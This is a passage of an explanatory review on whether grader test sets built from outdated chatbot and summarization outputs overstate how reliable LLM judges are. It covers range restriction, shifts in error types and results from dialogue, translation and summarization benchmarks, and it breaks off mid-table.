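# Do benchmarks built from outdated chatbot outputs overstate the quality of current systems?

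## How automatic graders are tested on stored chatbot responses

Developers can't check a chatbot's responses in open-ended conversation against an answer key, because almost any remark has many good replies. Human ratings are the most trusted measure of quality, but they are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers also use automatic graders, which are programs that score responses. Early graders counted the words a response shared with a human-written reply. Today researchers usually use an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) prompted or trained to score text.

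Automatic graders make mistakes, so researchers test them, commonly by comparing their scores with human ratings of chatbot responses that are years old, some from 2020 or earlier. Critics object that today's chatbots fail in different ways, and that a grader can do well on the old responses but still be unreliable on new ones. Whether this makes current systems look better than they are depends on what the test measures and which systems are meant.

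### From stored responses to a trusted grader

A chatbot or other model, called the response generator, first writes a set of responses. People rate each one, usually on several qualities such as fluency or relevance. Researchers store the responses and ratings together as a grader test set, called a meta-evaluation benchmark in the literature. Anyone with a new grader can then run it on the same responses and compute how closely its scores follow the human ratings. If the agreement is high, the grader is used on newer chatbots, whose responses nobody has rated. This assumes that agreement on the old responses carries over to the new ones.

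In an invented example of five responses, a response counts as flawed if people rate it below 3, and the grader flags any response it scores below 50.

| Response | Human rating (1–5) | Grader's score (0–100) | People's verdict | Grader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 80 | sound | sound |
| B | 4 | 90 | sound | sound |
| C | 3 | 70 | sound | sound |
| D | 2 | 60 | flawed | sound |
| E | 1 | 10 | flawed | flawed |

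Correlation measures how closely the two columns of scores move together, on a scale from -1 to 1. Pearson's correlation uses the values. Multiplying each human rating's difference from the average rating by the matching grader score's difference from the average score, then adding up the products, gives 170. Dividing this by √(10 × 3,880), where 10 and 3,880 are the sums of the squared differences in each column, gives 0.86. Spearman's correlation uses only the order. It is 0.90 here because the grader swaps A and B but ranks the rest correctly.

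Balanced accuracy averages the percentage of flawed responses a grader catches and the percentage of sound responses it passes. A grader that catches one of two flawed responses (50%) and passes all three sound ones (100%) has a balanced accuracy of 75%. A grader that passed all five would be right on three of them, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, no better than guessing.

All of these figures depend on who did the rating. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used one LLM judge to score 1,600 news summaries from SummEval, a grader test set for summarization that records the ratings of three experts and five crowdworkers separately. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers agreed well among themselves, and larger judges did not agree with them any better.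 The cause of the split is unknown, though the experts had seen one another's first-round scores. Dialogue test sets can also differ in their raters as well as their chatbots, and either difference can change the correlation.

### Overstated graders and overstated chatbots

"Current systems" can mean the graders or the chatbots that they grade, and each reading needs its own evidence.

If a grader agrees with people less on current chatbots' responses than on the stored ones, published figures overstate how well the grader works. The outdated responses are the cause only if their age explains the gap, rather than a change of raters, instructions or task.

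A grader overstates a chatbot's quality only if it wrongly passes more responses than it wrongly rejects. In the toy set, people find three of the five responses sound (60%), but the grader passes four (80%), so the chatbot looks better than it is. If the grader also rejected C by mistake, its balanced accuracy would fall to 58%, but it would pass three of the five responses and so estimate the chatbot's quality correctly. The claim that benchmarks overstate chatbots' quality therefore holds only if graders are lenient on balance and people report the scores without correcting them. Even then, a ranking of chatbots may be correct if the grader is equally lenient towards all of them.

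### Four dialogue test sets

Four collections of rated dialogue recur in the literature on LLM judges. Two come from Mehri and Eskenazi, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. For *USR* (2020), they took 60 conversation openings from each of two collections of human dialogue, Topical-Chat and PersonaChat. For Topical-Chat, they trained one small Transformer, the neural network design that current LLMs also use, and generated four responses to each opening from it, using different settings. For PersonaChat, they used three older kinds of model, including a sequence-to-sequence (Seq2Seq) network and a language model, both built on the LSTM, a network that processes text one word at a time. Each opening also has two human replies, which brings the totals to 360 responses for Topical-Chat and 300 for PersonaChat. Three dialogue researchers rated each response on whether it was understandable,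 natural, in context, interesting and informed by a given fact, and on its overall quality.

The machine responses in the Topical-Chat half are poor. Raters found 48% to 60% of them understandable, depending on the setting, and gave them 2.3 to 2.8 out of 5 overall, compared with 4.8 for the newly written human replies. Mehri and Eskenazi set out to collect responses of varying quality and did not try to build the best possible chatbot.

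Mehri and Eskenazi's other dataset, FED, contains whole conversations. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020), they collected ratings for 40 conversations between a person and Google's chatbot Meena, 44 between a person and the older chatbot Mitsuku, and 40 between two people. Five crowdworkers rated each conversation on ten aspects, such as coherence and depth, and three individual responses from it on eight others, such as relevance and fluency. They also rated their overall impression of each conversation and each of those responses.

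The other two sets come from the Dialogue System Technology Challenge (DSTC), a recurring research competition. For the tenth edition, the organizers gave teams 14 existing sets for development, including USR and FED, and held back five others for the final test (Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues, *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems*, 2021). The newest part of the hidden data has 9,500 responses rated for appropriateness, content, grammar and relevance. Eight models wrote most of these responses, from LSTM networks through DialoGPT and an early BlenderBot to GPT-3. The organizers also included human replies and random utterances. They said the eight models covered "a wide quality spectrum".

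In DSTC10, every team's grader agreed with people less closely on the hidden sets than on the development sets. One team's average correlation fell from 0.52, the highest on the development sets, to 0.02. A high correlation on familiar data therefore does not guarantee a high one on new data. The drop cannot be attributed to the age of the chatbots, because the hidden sets had new prompts and raters as well as new chatbots, and teams could tune their graders on the development sets.

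The eleventh edition was the first to include ChatGPT. In *Overview of Robust and Multilingual Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Rodríguez-Cantelar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added about 60 English conversations with ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and BlenderBot 3, and a larger Chinese collection with three other chatbots. With some DSTC10 material and translations, the multilingual test contains 4,839 rated responses and 277 rated conversations. Single responses were rated on almost the same aspects as before, namely appropriateness, content richness, grammar and relevance. One team's language model returned a constant score for grammar, and because a correlation can't be calculated from constant scores, the team submitted random numbers instead.

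### Which judges passed which tests

LLM judges arrived in 2023, and researchers tested them mostly on existing data. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Very Large Language Models on Dialog Evaluation* (Huynh, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic attempt to evaluate dialogue with models such as GPT-3. *GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) scored a text by the probability that a language model assigns to it. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) had the model write its own evaluation steps and then fill in a score, while *LLM-Eval* (Lin and Chen, 2023) used a single prompt to score all aspects. DialEvalML, which combined GPT-3.5 with smaller trained models, was the leading entry in DSTC11.

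| Grader | Tested by | Dialogue sets | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several LLMs | Huynh and colleagues | FED, DSTC10 | varies by model and aspect |
| GPTScore | Fu and colleagues | FED | 0.38 (responses), 0.54 (conversations) |
| G-Eval | Liu and colleagues | USR, Topical-Chat half | 0.59 |
| LLM-Eval | Lin and Chen | DSTC10, USR, FED and others | 0.38 (DSTC10), 0.58 (USR, Topical-Chat half), 0.71 (FED conversations) |
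| DialEvalML | Rodríguez-Cantelar and colleagues | DSTC11 | 0.49 (responses), 0.69 (conversations) |

The figures are Spearman correlations averaged over different aspects, so the rows do not rank the graders. The LLM-Eval row is more informative because the method stays the same while the data change. Its correlation was only 0.17 on conversations from DSTC9, an earlier round of the competition, so none of these figures alone represents LLM-Eval's overall accuracy.

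*A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) followed G-Eval in using only four of USR's six aspects: naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness. On those four, G-Eval did equally well with GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4. Liu and colleagues, who developed G-Eval, concluded that the test set was "relatively easy" for it. They also warned that text from high-quality systems is inherently hard to evaluate.

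In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2023) tested 30 LLMs as graders on 12 datasets, including USR and FED. Many of the datasets lacked human ratings for some aspects of quality, so the researchers used GPT-4 to fill the gaps. GPT-4 supplied every rating used for five of the six datasets of whole conversations, so much of the agreement reported on those six is with GPT-4 rather than with human raters.

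### The objection to outdated responses

Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024) reviewed this practice in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* and found it inadequate. They open with an example from FED in which one speaker mentions chatting with clients on the internet and the other asks what kind of service that involves. Mitsuku's stored response is "Is there only one?" Claude 3 Haiku, answering the same prompt in 2024, presents itself as a sort of digital concierge, and Llama 3 says it offers technical support. All three responses score 5 out of 5 for fluency. Mitsuku's scores 2 for relevance, and the two newer models' responses score 5. The overall scores are 2 for Mitsuku, 5 for Claude and 4 for Llama.

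Fluency ratings don't distinguish any of the three chatbots, and relevance ratings distinguish only the old one from the new ones. Mendonça and colleagues argue from this that old chatbots produce many responses with obvious faults, so a grader can achieve a high correlation just by detecting them. They add that because the rating guidelines were written around those faults, a response that is fluent and on topic but contradicts itself or gets a fact wrong may receive too high a rating. Both effects would make the grader look better than it is. The researchers propose rating responses from contemporary LLMs instead, mainly for coherence and common sense. In their small trial, annotators found no fluency errors in 100 dialogues written by GPT-3.5.

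The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is a single prompt and the scores come from GPT-4, which is itself the kind of grader being tested. Human ratings in FED support the point about fluency. Mehri and Eskenazi reported an average fluency of 2.83 out of 3 for Mitsuku, 2.90 for Meena and 2.80 for people. So by 2020, before any of the LLM judges existed, fluency scores no longer distinguished chatbots from humans on this set. Relevance scores varied almost as little. Clear differences remained only in ratings of whole conversations, where the overall scores were 3.10 out of 5 for Mitsuku, 4.11 for Meena and 4.60 for people. The idea that old chatbots make glaring errors therefore fits the Topical-Chat half of USR far better than it fits single responses in FED.

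The argument also concerns graders. Mendonça and colleagues did not try to measure whether anyone had overrated a current chatbot as a result. By their count, only DialEvalML had used the DSTC11 test data, the only one of the four sets with ChatGPT responses.

### The old sets in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the two sets from 2020. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied G-Eval's method to the Topical-Chat half of USR and to SummEval, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and models from the Qwen3 and Llama 4 families as judges. *DRE* (2025) compared graders built on Claude 3 and Gemini on three dialogue sets, including Topical-Chat, and most of the LLM-based graders had correlations above 0.6. *ChatChecker* (2025), a framework for testing dialogue systems, found a correlation of 0.68 for its GPT-4o rater on FED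 conversations, but only 0.22 to 0.27 on three sets of conversations with a practical task, such as making a booking. Newer material exists, including a 2025 DSTC track that covers ten aspects of whole conversations, described in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (2025).

Researchers also rely on earlier test results when they use a grader in new ways. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) chose LLM-Eval because its scores had previously agreed with people's, but ran it on GPT-4o instead of the original Claude model and used it to score similarity of style, which the original tests did not cover. The study did compare these scores with new human ratings.

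*DiaSynth* (2024), a system that generates synthetic conversations, scored dialogues from GPT-4o, Llama 3 and smaller models with three automatic graders: G-Eval, GPTScore and the FED metric, an older grader that Mehri and Eskenazi had published with the FED conversations. GPTScore and the FED metric had both been validated on those conversations, but they gave conflicting results for GPT-4o on the newer dialogues. On the FED metric, GPT-4o and Llama 3 came close to a perfect score on most criteria, while GPTScore ranked GPT-4o last.

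## How a wide spread of quality raises a grader's correlation with people

A grader's correlation with people depends partly on which responses they both score. If some responses are excellent and others barely make sense, even a rough grader will put most of them in the right order. If the responses are all about equally good, the same grader's small mistakes are enough to scramble the order, and the correlation falls. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

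The older dialogue sets have a wide spread of quality. The Topical-Chat half of USR mixes good human replies with poor machine ones, and DSTC10's hidden data include random utterances. A grader's high correlation with people on such sets may not carry over to current chatbots that are all fairly good.

### The arithmetic of range restriction

Suppose that a grader's score rises in a straight line with the human rating, apart from random errors, and that these errors are typically the same size for good and bad responses. Let r be the correlation on the original responses. Let u be the spread of human ratings among the new responses divided by the spread among the original ones, with spread measured as the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average). The correlation on the new responses is then

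r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The formula comes from splitting the variance of the grader's scores into two parts. If the total variance on the original responses is 1, differences in human ratings account for r² of it and the grader's errors account for the remaining 1 − r². Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so multiplying the spread of the ratings by u changes the first part to r²u². The second part stays the same. Dividing the first part by the new total gives the new squared correlation, and its square root is r′.

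For a grader with a correlation of 0.70, halving the spread gives 0.35 / √(0.51 + 0.1225), or about 0.44.

| Spread of human ratings, relative to the original | Correlation | Pairs of responses in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 65% |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 59% |

The last column assumes that ratings and scores both follow a bell curve. Guessing would put 50% of pairs in the right order. The grader's errors are the same size in all three rows. If the original ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the errors are also about one point. That is about the size of the typical difference in quality in the top row, but more than three times the typical difference in the bottom row.

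A grader's correlation with people can therefore be lower on new responses even if the grader has not become worse. The lower correlation still means that the grader separates the new responses less well, which is what matters to a developer choosing between two current chatbots. A correlation of 0.70 from a test set with a wide spread of quality overstates how well the grader can guide that choice. Correlation does not measure whether the grader overrates chatbots, because adding ten points to every score would leave the correlation unchanged.

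The formula also helps to identify drops in correlation that have causes other than range restriction. Range restriction can bring a positive correlation close to zero but not below it. It also can't change which of two graders tested on the same responses has the higher correlation. If the spread halves and the correlation drops from 0.70 to 0.20, range restriction explains only the drop to 0.44. The rest must come from larger grader errors, less consistent human ratings or chance.

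Real data can violate the formula's assumptions. A grader's errors may grow if newer chatbots make mistakes that are harder to detect. If every response gets the same rating, the correlation can't be calculated.

### Single responses and whole systems

Besides comparing scores response by response, researchers test how well a grader ranks whole systems by their average scores. Averaging cancels many random errors, so a grader can be unreliable on single responses and still rank systems well. A common measure for rankings is Kendall's τ (tau), the share of pairs of systems that the grader and people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.8 means they agree on 90% of pairs.

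A grader can rank systems much as people do and still agree poorly with them on single responses. *Judging the Judges* (2025) reports on a challenge in which LLM judges labelled search results as more or less relevant. Some entries ranked the search systems almost as people did, with a τ above 0.9, but their agreement with people on single results was poor. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.18. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) points out a similar gap in Mehri and Eskenazi's dialogue results, where graders that ranked the systems perfectly had correlations from 0.12 to 0.61 on single responses. Each half of USR has only five or six sources of responses to rank, counting the human ones, so a perfect ranking there is weaker evidence than it sounds.

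With so few systems, one very bad one can produce most of the correlation, as in this invented example.

| System | Average human rating (1–5) | Average grader score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 71 |
| B | 4.1 | 73 |
| C | 4.2 | 70 |
| D | 4.3 | 72 |
| E | 2.0 | 40 |

Among the four good systems, Pearson's correlation between the grader's scores and the human ratings is exactly 0. Including E raises it to 0.99. Kendall's τ rises only from 0 to 0.4, because it doesn't depend on how far E is behind the others. Including E doesn't make the grader any better at finding the best of the four good systems.

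### Translation systems with and without the worst ones

The most detailed evidence comes from machine translation, because the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests graders every year on the systems that enter its translation competition. The 2019 round covered 233 systems in 18 language pairs. For English to German, the grader BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, had a correlation of 0.97 with people's scores across all the systems, in large part because one system was far worse than the rest. In *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019) repeated the calculation on only the best systems. The correlation fell below 0.5 for the top ten and became negative for the top six and the top four.

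Ma and colleagues concluded that BLEU was no longer reliable for judging the best systems. But as the weaker systems were removed, the common graders' correlations with people clearly declined in only seven of the 18 language pairs. They did not decline strongly for English to Czech, for example, and they rose for English to Chinese.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed these results to test whether graders do worse on strong systems. Going from all systems to the top four shrinks the sample as well as raising its quality, so they used windows of a fixed size, either four or eight systems, and moved them from the worst systems to the best. They found no consistent trend in the correlation, which should have fallen steadily if strong systems were the problem. The correlations in small windows were also very unstable. For German to English, BLEU's correlation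 was close to 1 on the systems ranked second to fifth and close to -1 on the top four, although the two groups share three systems.

Comparing language pairs didn't support the idea either. In four pairs, the best systems were close to human quality. As the weaker systems were dropped, the correlation fell in two of these pairs, stayed level in one and rose in one. It also fell for English to Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality. Mathur and colleagues suggest that the low values come from small samples of systems that are close together in quality, whether good or bad. This would be range restriction combined with chance, which can explain the negative values that range restriction alone can't.

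They also measured how much the outliers mattered, by removing systems whose human scores were unusually far from the median.

| Translation direction | Grader | Correlation, all systems | Correlation, outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to German | ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| English to German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | -0.01 |
| English to Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
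| Lithuanian to English | BLEU | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gujarati to English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

ESIM is a trained neural network that compares a translation with a human one, while YiSi-2 compares it directly with the source text. For English to German, removing two of the 22 systems widened a small gap between BLEU and ESIM into a clear one. Range restriction would have this effect. BLEU's fall matches the formula if the spread of quality shrank to about 0.35 of its original size, and the same shrinkage would lower a correlation of 0.99 to about 0.93, which matches ESIM's fall. YiSi-2's correlation should have stayed above 0.6, but it fell further. Its high original correlation came almost entirely from giving the worst system a low score.

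For Gujarati, however, removing a very bad system raised most graders' correlation with people, because scoring that system too highly had been their worst mistake. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation calculated without outliers.

### Summaries from 25 top-scoring systems

Summarization researchers were already worried about outdated data before LLM judges existed. Many had chosen their graders using human ratings from two competitions held at the Text Analysis Conference (TAC) in 2008 and 2009. To replace those ratings, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, collected new human judgments of summaries from 25 of the best systems of their time. Fourteen systems were abstractive (they wrote new sentences) and 11 were extractive (they copied sentences from the article). For each of 100 news articles,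 the researchers broke a human summary into up to 16 short facts, and four crowdworkers marked which of those facts each system's summary contained. For each article, the researchers discarded the worker who disagreed most often with the majority, then used the majority verdict of the rest.

The best graders on the old data were not the best on the new data. MoverScore, which compares word meanings, and JS-2, which compares how often pairs of words occur, did best on the old TAC data, but their correlations with people were only about 0.1 on the new extractive systems. ROUGE-2, a simple count of word pairs shared with a human summary, did best on the new data overall. Range restriction alone can't reorder graders, so something else must have changed. The task was different too, so the cause may not be the systems' age. The TAC systems summarized several articles at once, and graders could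 compare each result with several human summaries, whereas the new data had one article and one human summary for each result.

Bhandari and colleagues also measured the correlations using only the best systems. On the 2008 data and on all 25 new systems together, correlations fell as fewer systems were kept, and some became negative. But ROUGE-2 still correlated strongly with human judgments on the abstractive systems, however few were kept, and the correlations of several simple graders rose on the extractive systems. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance because there were so few systems.

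In one case, MoverScore's correlation with human judgments was 0.74 across extractive summaries of the same article, but 0.05 across the systems' average scores. Averaging may have cancelled most of the real differences between these systems along with the random errors, but it would not have cancelled any consistent preference for one system's style.

In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) used the same data and SummEval to imitate the comparisons developers make in practice. They surveyed recent papers and found that new systems typically improved on earlier ones by only 0.5 points on ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words. They therefore calculated τ only for pairs of systems whose scores were that close.

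| Data | τ for ROUGE-1, all pairs | τ for ROUGE-1, pairs up to 0.5 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (16 systems) | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Bhandari and colleagues (25 systems) | 0.73 | 0.0 |

So when two systems differed by a typical published improvement, ROUGE-1 was little or no better than chance at picking the one people preferred. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare word meanings, did better, but its τ on SummEval also fell, from 0.77 on all pairs to 0.42 on the closest 20%.

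These estimates are rough because SummEval's 16 systems form 120 pairs, so the closest 20% are only 24 pairs. The human rankings are also uncertain. Deutsch and colleagues compared human rankings based on different random samples of articles, and the rankings agreed with one another only up to a τ of about 0.8 to 0.85. Some of the apparent grader errors among close pairs are therefore probably errors in the human scores.

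### LLM judges and the best systems

The translation and summarization graders in these studies are much weaker than today's LLM judges. A better grader makes smaller errors, so its correlation with people falls less when the spread of quality narrows, but it still falls. Recent evidence on this comes mainly from search, where LLM judges now label results that human assessors used to label.

Dietz and colleagues tested an LLM judge called UMBRELA on data from the 2024 retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) track at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. RAG systems look up passages before writing an answer, and the experiment covered the lookup step. UMBRELA and human assessors ranked the top 60 systems similarly (τ = 0.84). The researchers then re-sorted every system's results by UMBRELA's grades and had UMBRELA score them again. The τ fell to 0.63 for the 60 systems and to 0.44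 for the best 20, where UMBRELA and the assessors ranked about 28% of pairs of systems in opposite order.

This experiment mainly tests circular grading, in which a system uses the same judge that later scores it. Twelve of the re-sorted systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels, so the fall from 0.84 to 0.63 doesn't measure range restriction. Range restriction would produce a further fall like the one to 0.44, but circular grading may also reduce agreement with human labels most among the best systems, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

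In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) argue that adding systems of varied quality can inflate a ranking correlation even if the judge struggles to tell the best ones apart. In their experiments on two earlier TREC collections, LLM judges had limited ability to detect small differences between search systems, even when those differences were statistically significant according to human labels. The judges also favoured search systems built on LLMs, which could distort a ranking of current systems even if their quality varied widely.

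The preregistered study *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (November 2026) shows how little a ranking of a few systems can reveal about a judge. Five LLM judges each decided 4,000 head-to-head comparisons among nine systems, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings with one based on human votes. Two judges had a τ of 0.889, two had 0.667 and one had 0.167. The median of 0.667 was below the threshold of 0.8 set in advance. Nine systems form only 36 pairs, so a judge with a τ of 0.667 disagrees with the human ranking on just four more pairs than a judge with 0.889.

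For every judge, the observed τ was also within the range expected if its disagreements with people were random. The ranking alone could not show whether a judge made random errors or consistently favoured certain systems. Comparing only the top five systems would be even coarser, because five systems form only ten pairs and reversing one pair changes τ by 0.2.

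## Why the errors of older systems are easier to detect

Old responses can also make a grader look good because older systems made more obvious mistakes. Range restriction can lower a correlation even if the grader's errors stay the same size, but when mistakes become harder to spot, the grader misses a larger share of the flawed responses. Researchers have studied this mostly in summaries, because people can check each statement in a summary against the source text.

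### How the mix of errors sets the detection rate

Suppose that each flawed response contains one type of error. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be each type's share of the flawed responses, and let d₁, d₂ and so on be the rates at which the grader catches them. The grader's overall detection rate is then

D = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + …

In this invented example, an old system has written 100 flawed responses.

| Error type | Flawed responses | Detection rate | Caught |
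|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 40 | 95% | 38 |
| Wrong name or number | 40 | 70% | 28 |
| Plausible but unsupported claim | 20 | 30% | 6 |

The grader catches 72 of the 100 flawed responses. If a newer system answers the same prompts and makes the same mistakes, except that it never repeats itself, 60 flawed responses remain, and the grader catches 34 of them, or 57%. The grader's overall detection rate falls by 15 points, although its rate for each type of error is unchanged. If it passes 80% of sound responses in both cases, its balanced accuracy falls from 76% to 68%.

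Although the old detection rate of 72% would overstate how well the grader works on the new responses, the grader doesn't pass more flawed responses from the new system. It passes 26, compared with 28 from the old one.

The overall detection rate can also fall because one type of error becomes harder to detect. For example, a wrong name may be harder to notice in a summary that is otherwise accurate. To distinguish this from a change in the mix of error types, researchers need to know how often each type occurs and how often it is detected, for both old and new systems.

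### The same graders on older and newer summaries

*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed comparison by age. Its dataset, AggreFact, combines nine sets of news summaries with human judgments of factual accuracy and sorts the summaries into three groups by the model that wrote them. The oldest group comes mostly from networks that predate the Transformer, the middle group from early Transformer models such as BERTSum and GPT-2, and the newest from BART, PEGASUS and T5.

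They tested nine graders that judge whether a summary agrees with its article. Five use trained models. QAFactEval, for instance, generates questions from the summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers, while the two versions of SummaC check whether sentences in the article imply each sentence of the summary. The other four graders are different prompts for ChatGPT. These are their balanced accuracies on summaries of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail (CNN/DM):

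| Grader | Oldest models | Early Transformers | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3% | 76.5% | 63.3% |
| DAE | 69.7% | 67.9% | 59.4% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |
| ChatGPT, one to five stars | 71.2% | 65.8% | 55.8% |
| ChatGPT, score from 0 to 100 | 71.0% | 63.6% | 48.0% |
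| ChatGPT, reasoning first | 66.7% | 60.4% | 49.7% |

Every grader did worse on the newest summaries than on the oldest. Scores fell by an average of 10.4 points for the five trained graders and 12.8 points for all nine. Two of the ChatGPT prompts did no better than guessing on the newest summaries.

The best grader also depends on the age of the summaries. QAFactEval leads on the oldest group, SummaC-ZS on the middle one and SummaC-Conv on the newest. A single score for the whole collection obscures these differences because 70% of the CNN/DM test summaries come from the oldest models. Weighting QAFactEval's three scores by the 2,166, 375 and 559 summaries in each group gives an average of about 75.6%, which is 14 points above its score on the newest group. The same calculation gives SummaC-Conv about 76.2%. A developer who saw only these averages would consider the two graders equally good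 and miss that SummaC-Conv scores almost nine points higher on the newest summaries.

Different annotators could have caused the fall, since the nine sets used different raters and instructions. Three of the sets, SummEval, FRANK and Polytope, contain summaries from all three age groups, so they allow a comparison within one set of annotations. Polytope is of little use here because only 34 of its test summaries come from the newest models, and the trained graders' scores on them range from 18% to 97%. On the other two, the trained graders' average fell by about 10 points, from 74.0% to 64.0% on SummEval and from 71.3% to 60.9% on FRANK. Individual graders were less consistent, with SummaC-Conv's score falling by 13 points on FRANK but rising by almost three on SummEval. These two sets have only 175 and 200 summaries from the newest models, so such differences may be partly chance.

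### Which errors the graders missed

Tang and colleagues attribute the high scores on old summaries to obvious errors, such as repetition, that newer models no longer make. Their data on error types support this only in part. They divided errors into those that add information not in the article and those that distort what the article says. Combining their figures for the subtypes shows that QAFactEval caught about 73% of the CNN/DM summaries whose only errors were additions and 55% of those whose only errors were distortions.

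By the error-mix formula, a complete switch from added to distorted information would lower QAFactEval's detection rate by 18 points and its balanced accuracy by 9. Its balanced accuracy actually fell by almost 19 points, even though the mix of errors barely changed. Added information made up roughly half of the errors throughout, and its share fell only slightly in newer models.

A shift between these two broad types of error thus explains little of the fall. Errors within each type may have become less obvious, which the categories wouldn't show because they don't distinguish an absurd addition from a plausible one. QAFactEval may also have rejected sound summaries more often. The detection rates can't settle this, because they combine summaries of all ages, most of them from older models.

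### Why the fall doesn't appear on XSum

AggreFact also contains summaries from XSum, a dataset of news articles with one-sentence summaries. On these, by contrast, six of the eight graders that Tang and colleagues could compare fairly scored higher on summaries from the newest models than on those from the oldest. QAFactEval rose from 60.5% to 65.9%, and the average rose from 58.3% to 60.1%. Tang and colleagues left DAE out of the comparison because it had been trained on some of the older summaries.

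One possible reason is that the old XSum summaries were never easy to grade. XSum summaries rephrase the article heavily and contain many errors even when a good model writes them. Added information accounted for about 70% of the errors in both old and new summaries. If the mix of errors doesn't change, the formula predicts no fall.

The human labels may be another reason. All the older XSum summaries come from one set, XSumFaith, and all the newest ones from four others, so we can't compare old and new summaries within a single set as we can for CNN/DM. Annotators disagree about what counts as an error. When Tang and colleagues removed duplicates from the whole collection, they found 98 summaries that XSumFaith and FRANK had labelled differently. Stricter or looser labelling could hide a fall on XSum or create an apparent rise.

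Most of these graders return a number, so the results also depend on the threshold a score must reach to count as a pass. Tang and colleagues used validation data to choose a separate threshold for each grader, dataset and age group. Each grader's threshold was therefore adjusted to the newer summaries, so an outdated threshold can't explain the fall on CNN/DM. However, a developer who sets a threshold on old summaries and keeps it may get worse results on both CNN/DM and XSum than those reported.

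The ranking of graders on the newest summaries depends on such choices. A second test used one threshold per grader for all the newest CNN/DM summaries. QAFactEval rose from 61.6% to 67.8%, SummaC-Conv fell from 70.3% to 61.0%, and QuestEval came first with 70.2%. The margins of error were three to four points. Something besides the thresholds also affected the scores, because the yes-or-no ChatGPT prompt, which has no threshold, fell from 66.2% to 56.3%. Presumably the second test combined the summaries from different sets before calculating accuracy, while the first averaged the sets' separate scores. The drop in accuracy from older to newer CNN/DM summaries is therefore better established than the ranking of graders on the newest ones.

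### Summaries by modern language models

BART, PEGASUS and T5 are now outdated too. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) extended the comparison to LLMs in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*. They hired two linguists to mark errors in GPT-4's and Alpaca-13B's summaries of everyday conversations, and compared the results with existing annotations of summaries by BART and similar models.

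About 38% of the LLMs' errors, but only 1% of BART's, were what the researchers call circumstantial inferences, which are plausible conclusions that the conversation suggests but doesn't state. In one example, a speaker calls another "honey" and the summary describes them as parent and daughter.

A simple ChatGPT grader had a balanced accuracy of 73.0% on the older models' summaries and 60.3% on the LLMs' summaries. A second grader, with a separate prompt for each error type and a few examples, scored 75.6% on the older models' summaries and 70.3% on the LLMs', reducing the gap from about 13 points to 5. Designing the grader for the new errors therefore avoided much of the loss. Four older graders scored between 40% and 51% on both groups, so they were little or no better than guessing even on the older models' summaries.

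Stricter annotation may explain part of the gap, because different people labelled the old and new summaries. Ferracane and colleagues also accept that some circumstantial inferences are reasonable in casual conversation. A grader that accepts such an inference may label a summary differently from the annotators without misleading a reader.

Newer test sets have largely replaced the old summaries. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) combined ten datasets into LLM-AggreFact, in which most of the claims come from recent models. It kept only the newest group of summaries from the original AggreFact and added LLM-written meeting summaries and answers to search queries. This makes the overall score more relevant to current systems, but the datasets also differ in task and source material, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a system's age.

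The same caution applies to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), which ran one group of graders on AggreFact's newest summaries and three sets written by LLMs. RAGTruth includes summaries by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, TofuEval covers meetings, and FaithBench has summaries by ten LLMs. The table shows balanced accuracy for some of the graders. GPT-4o and o3-mini used the same prompt.

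| Grader | AggreFact, newest models | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
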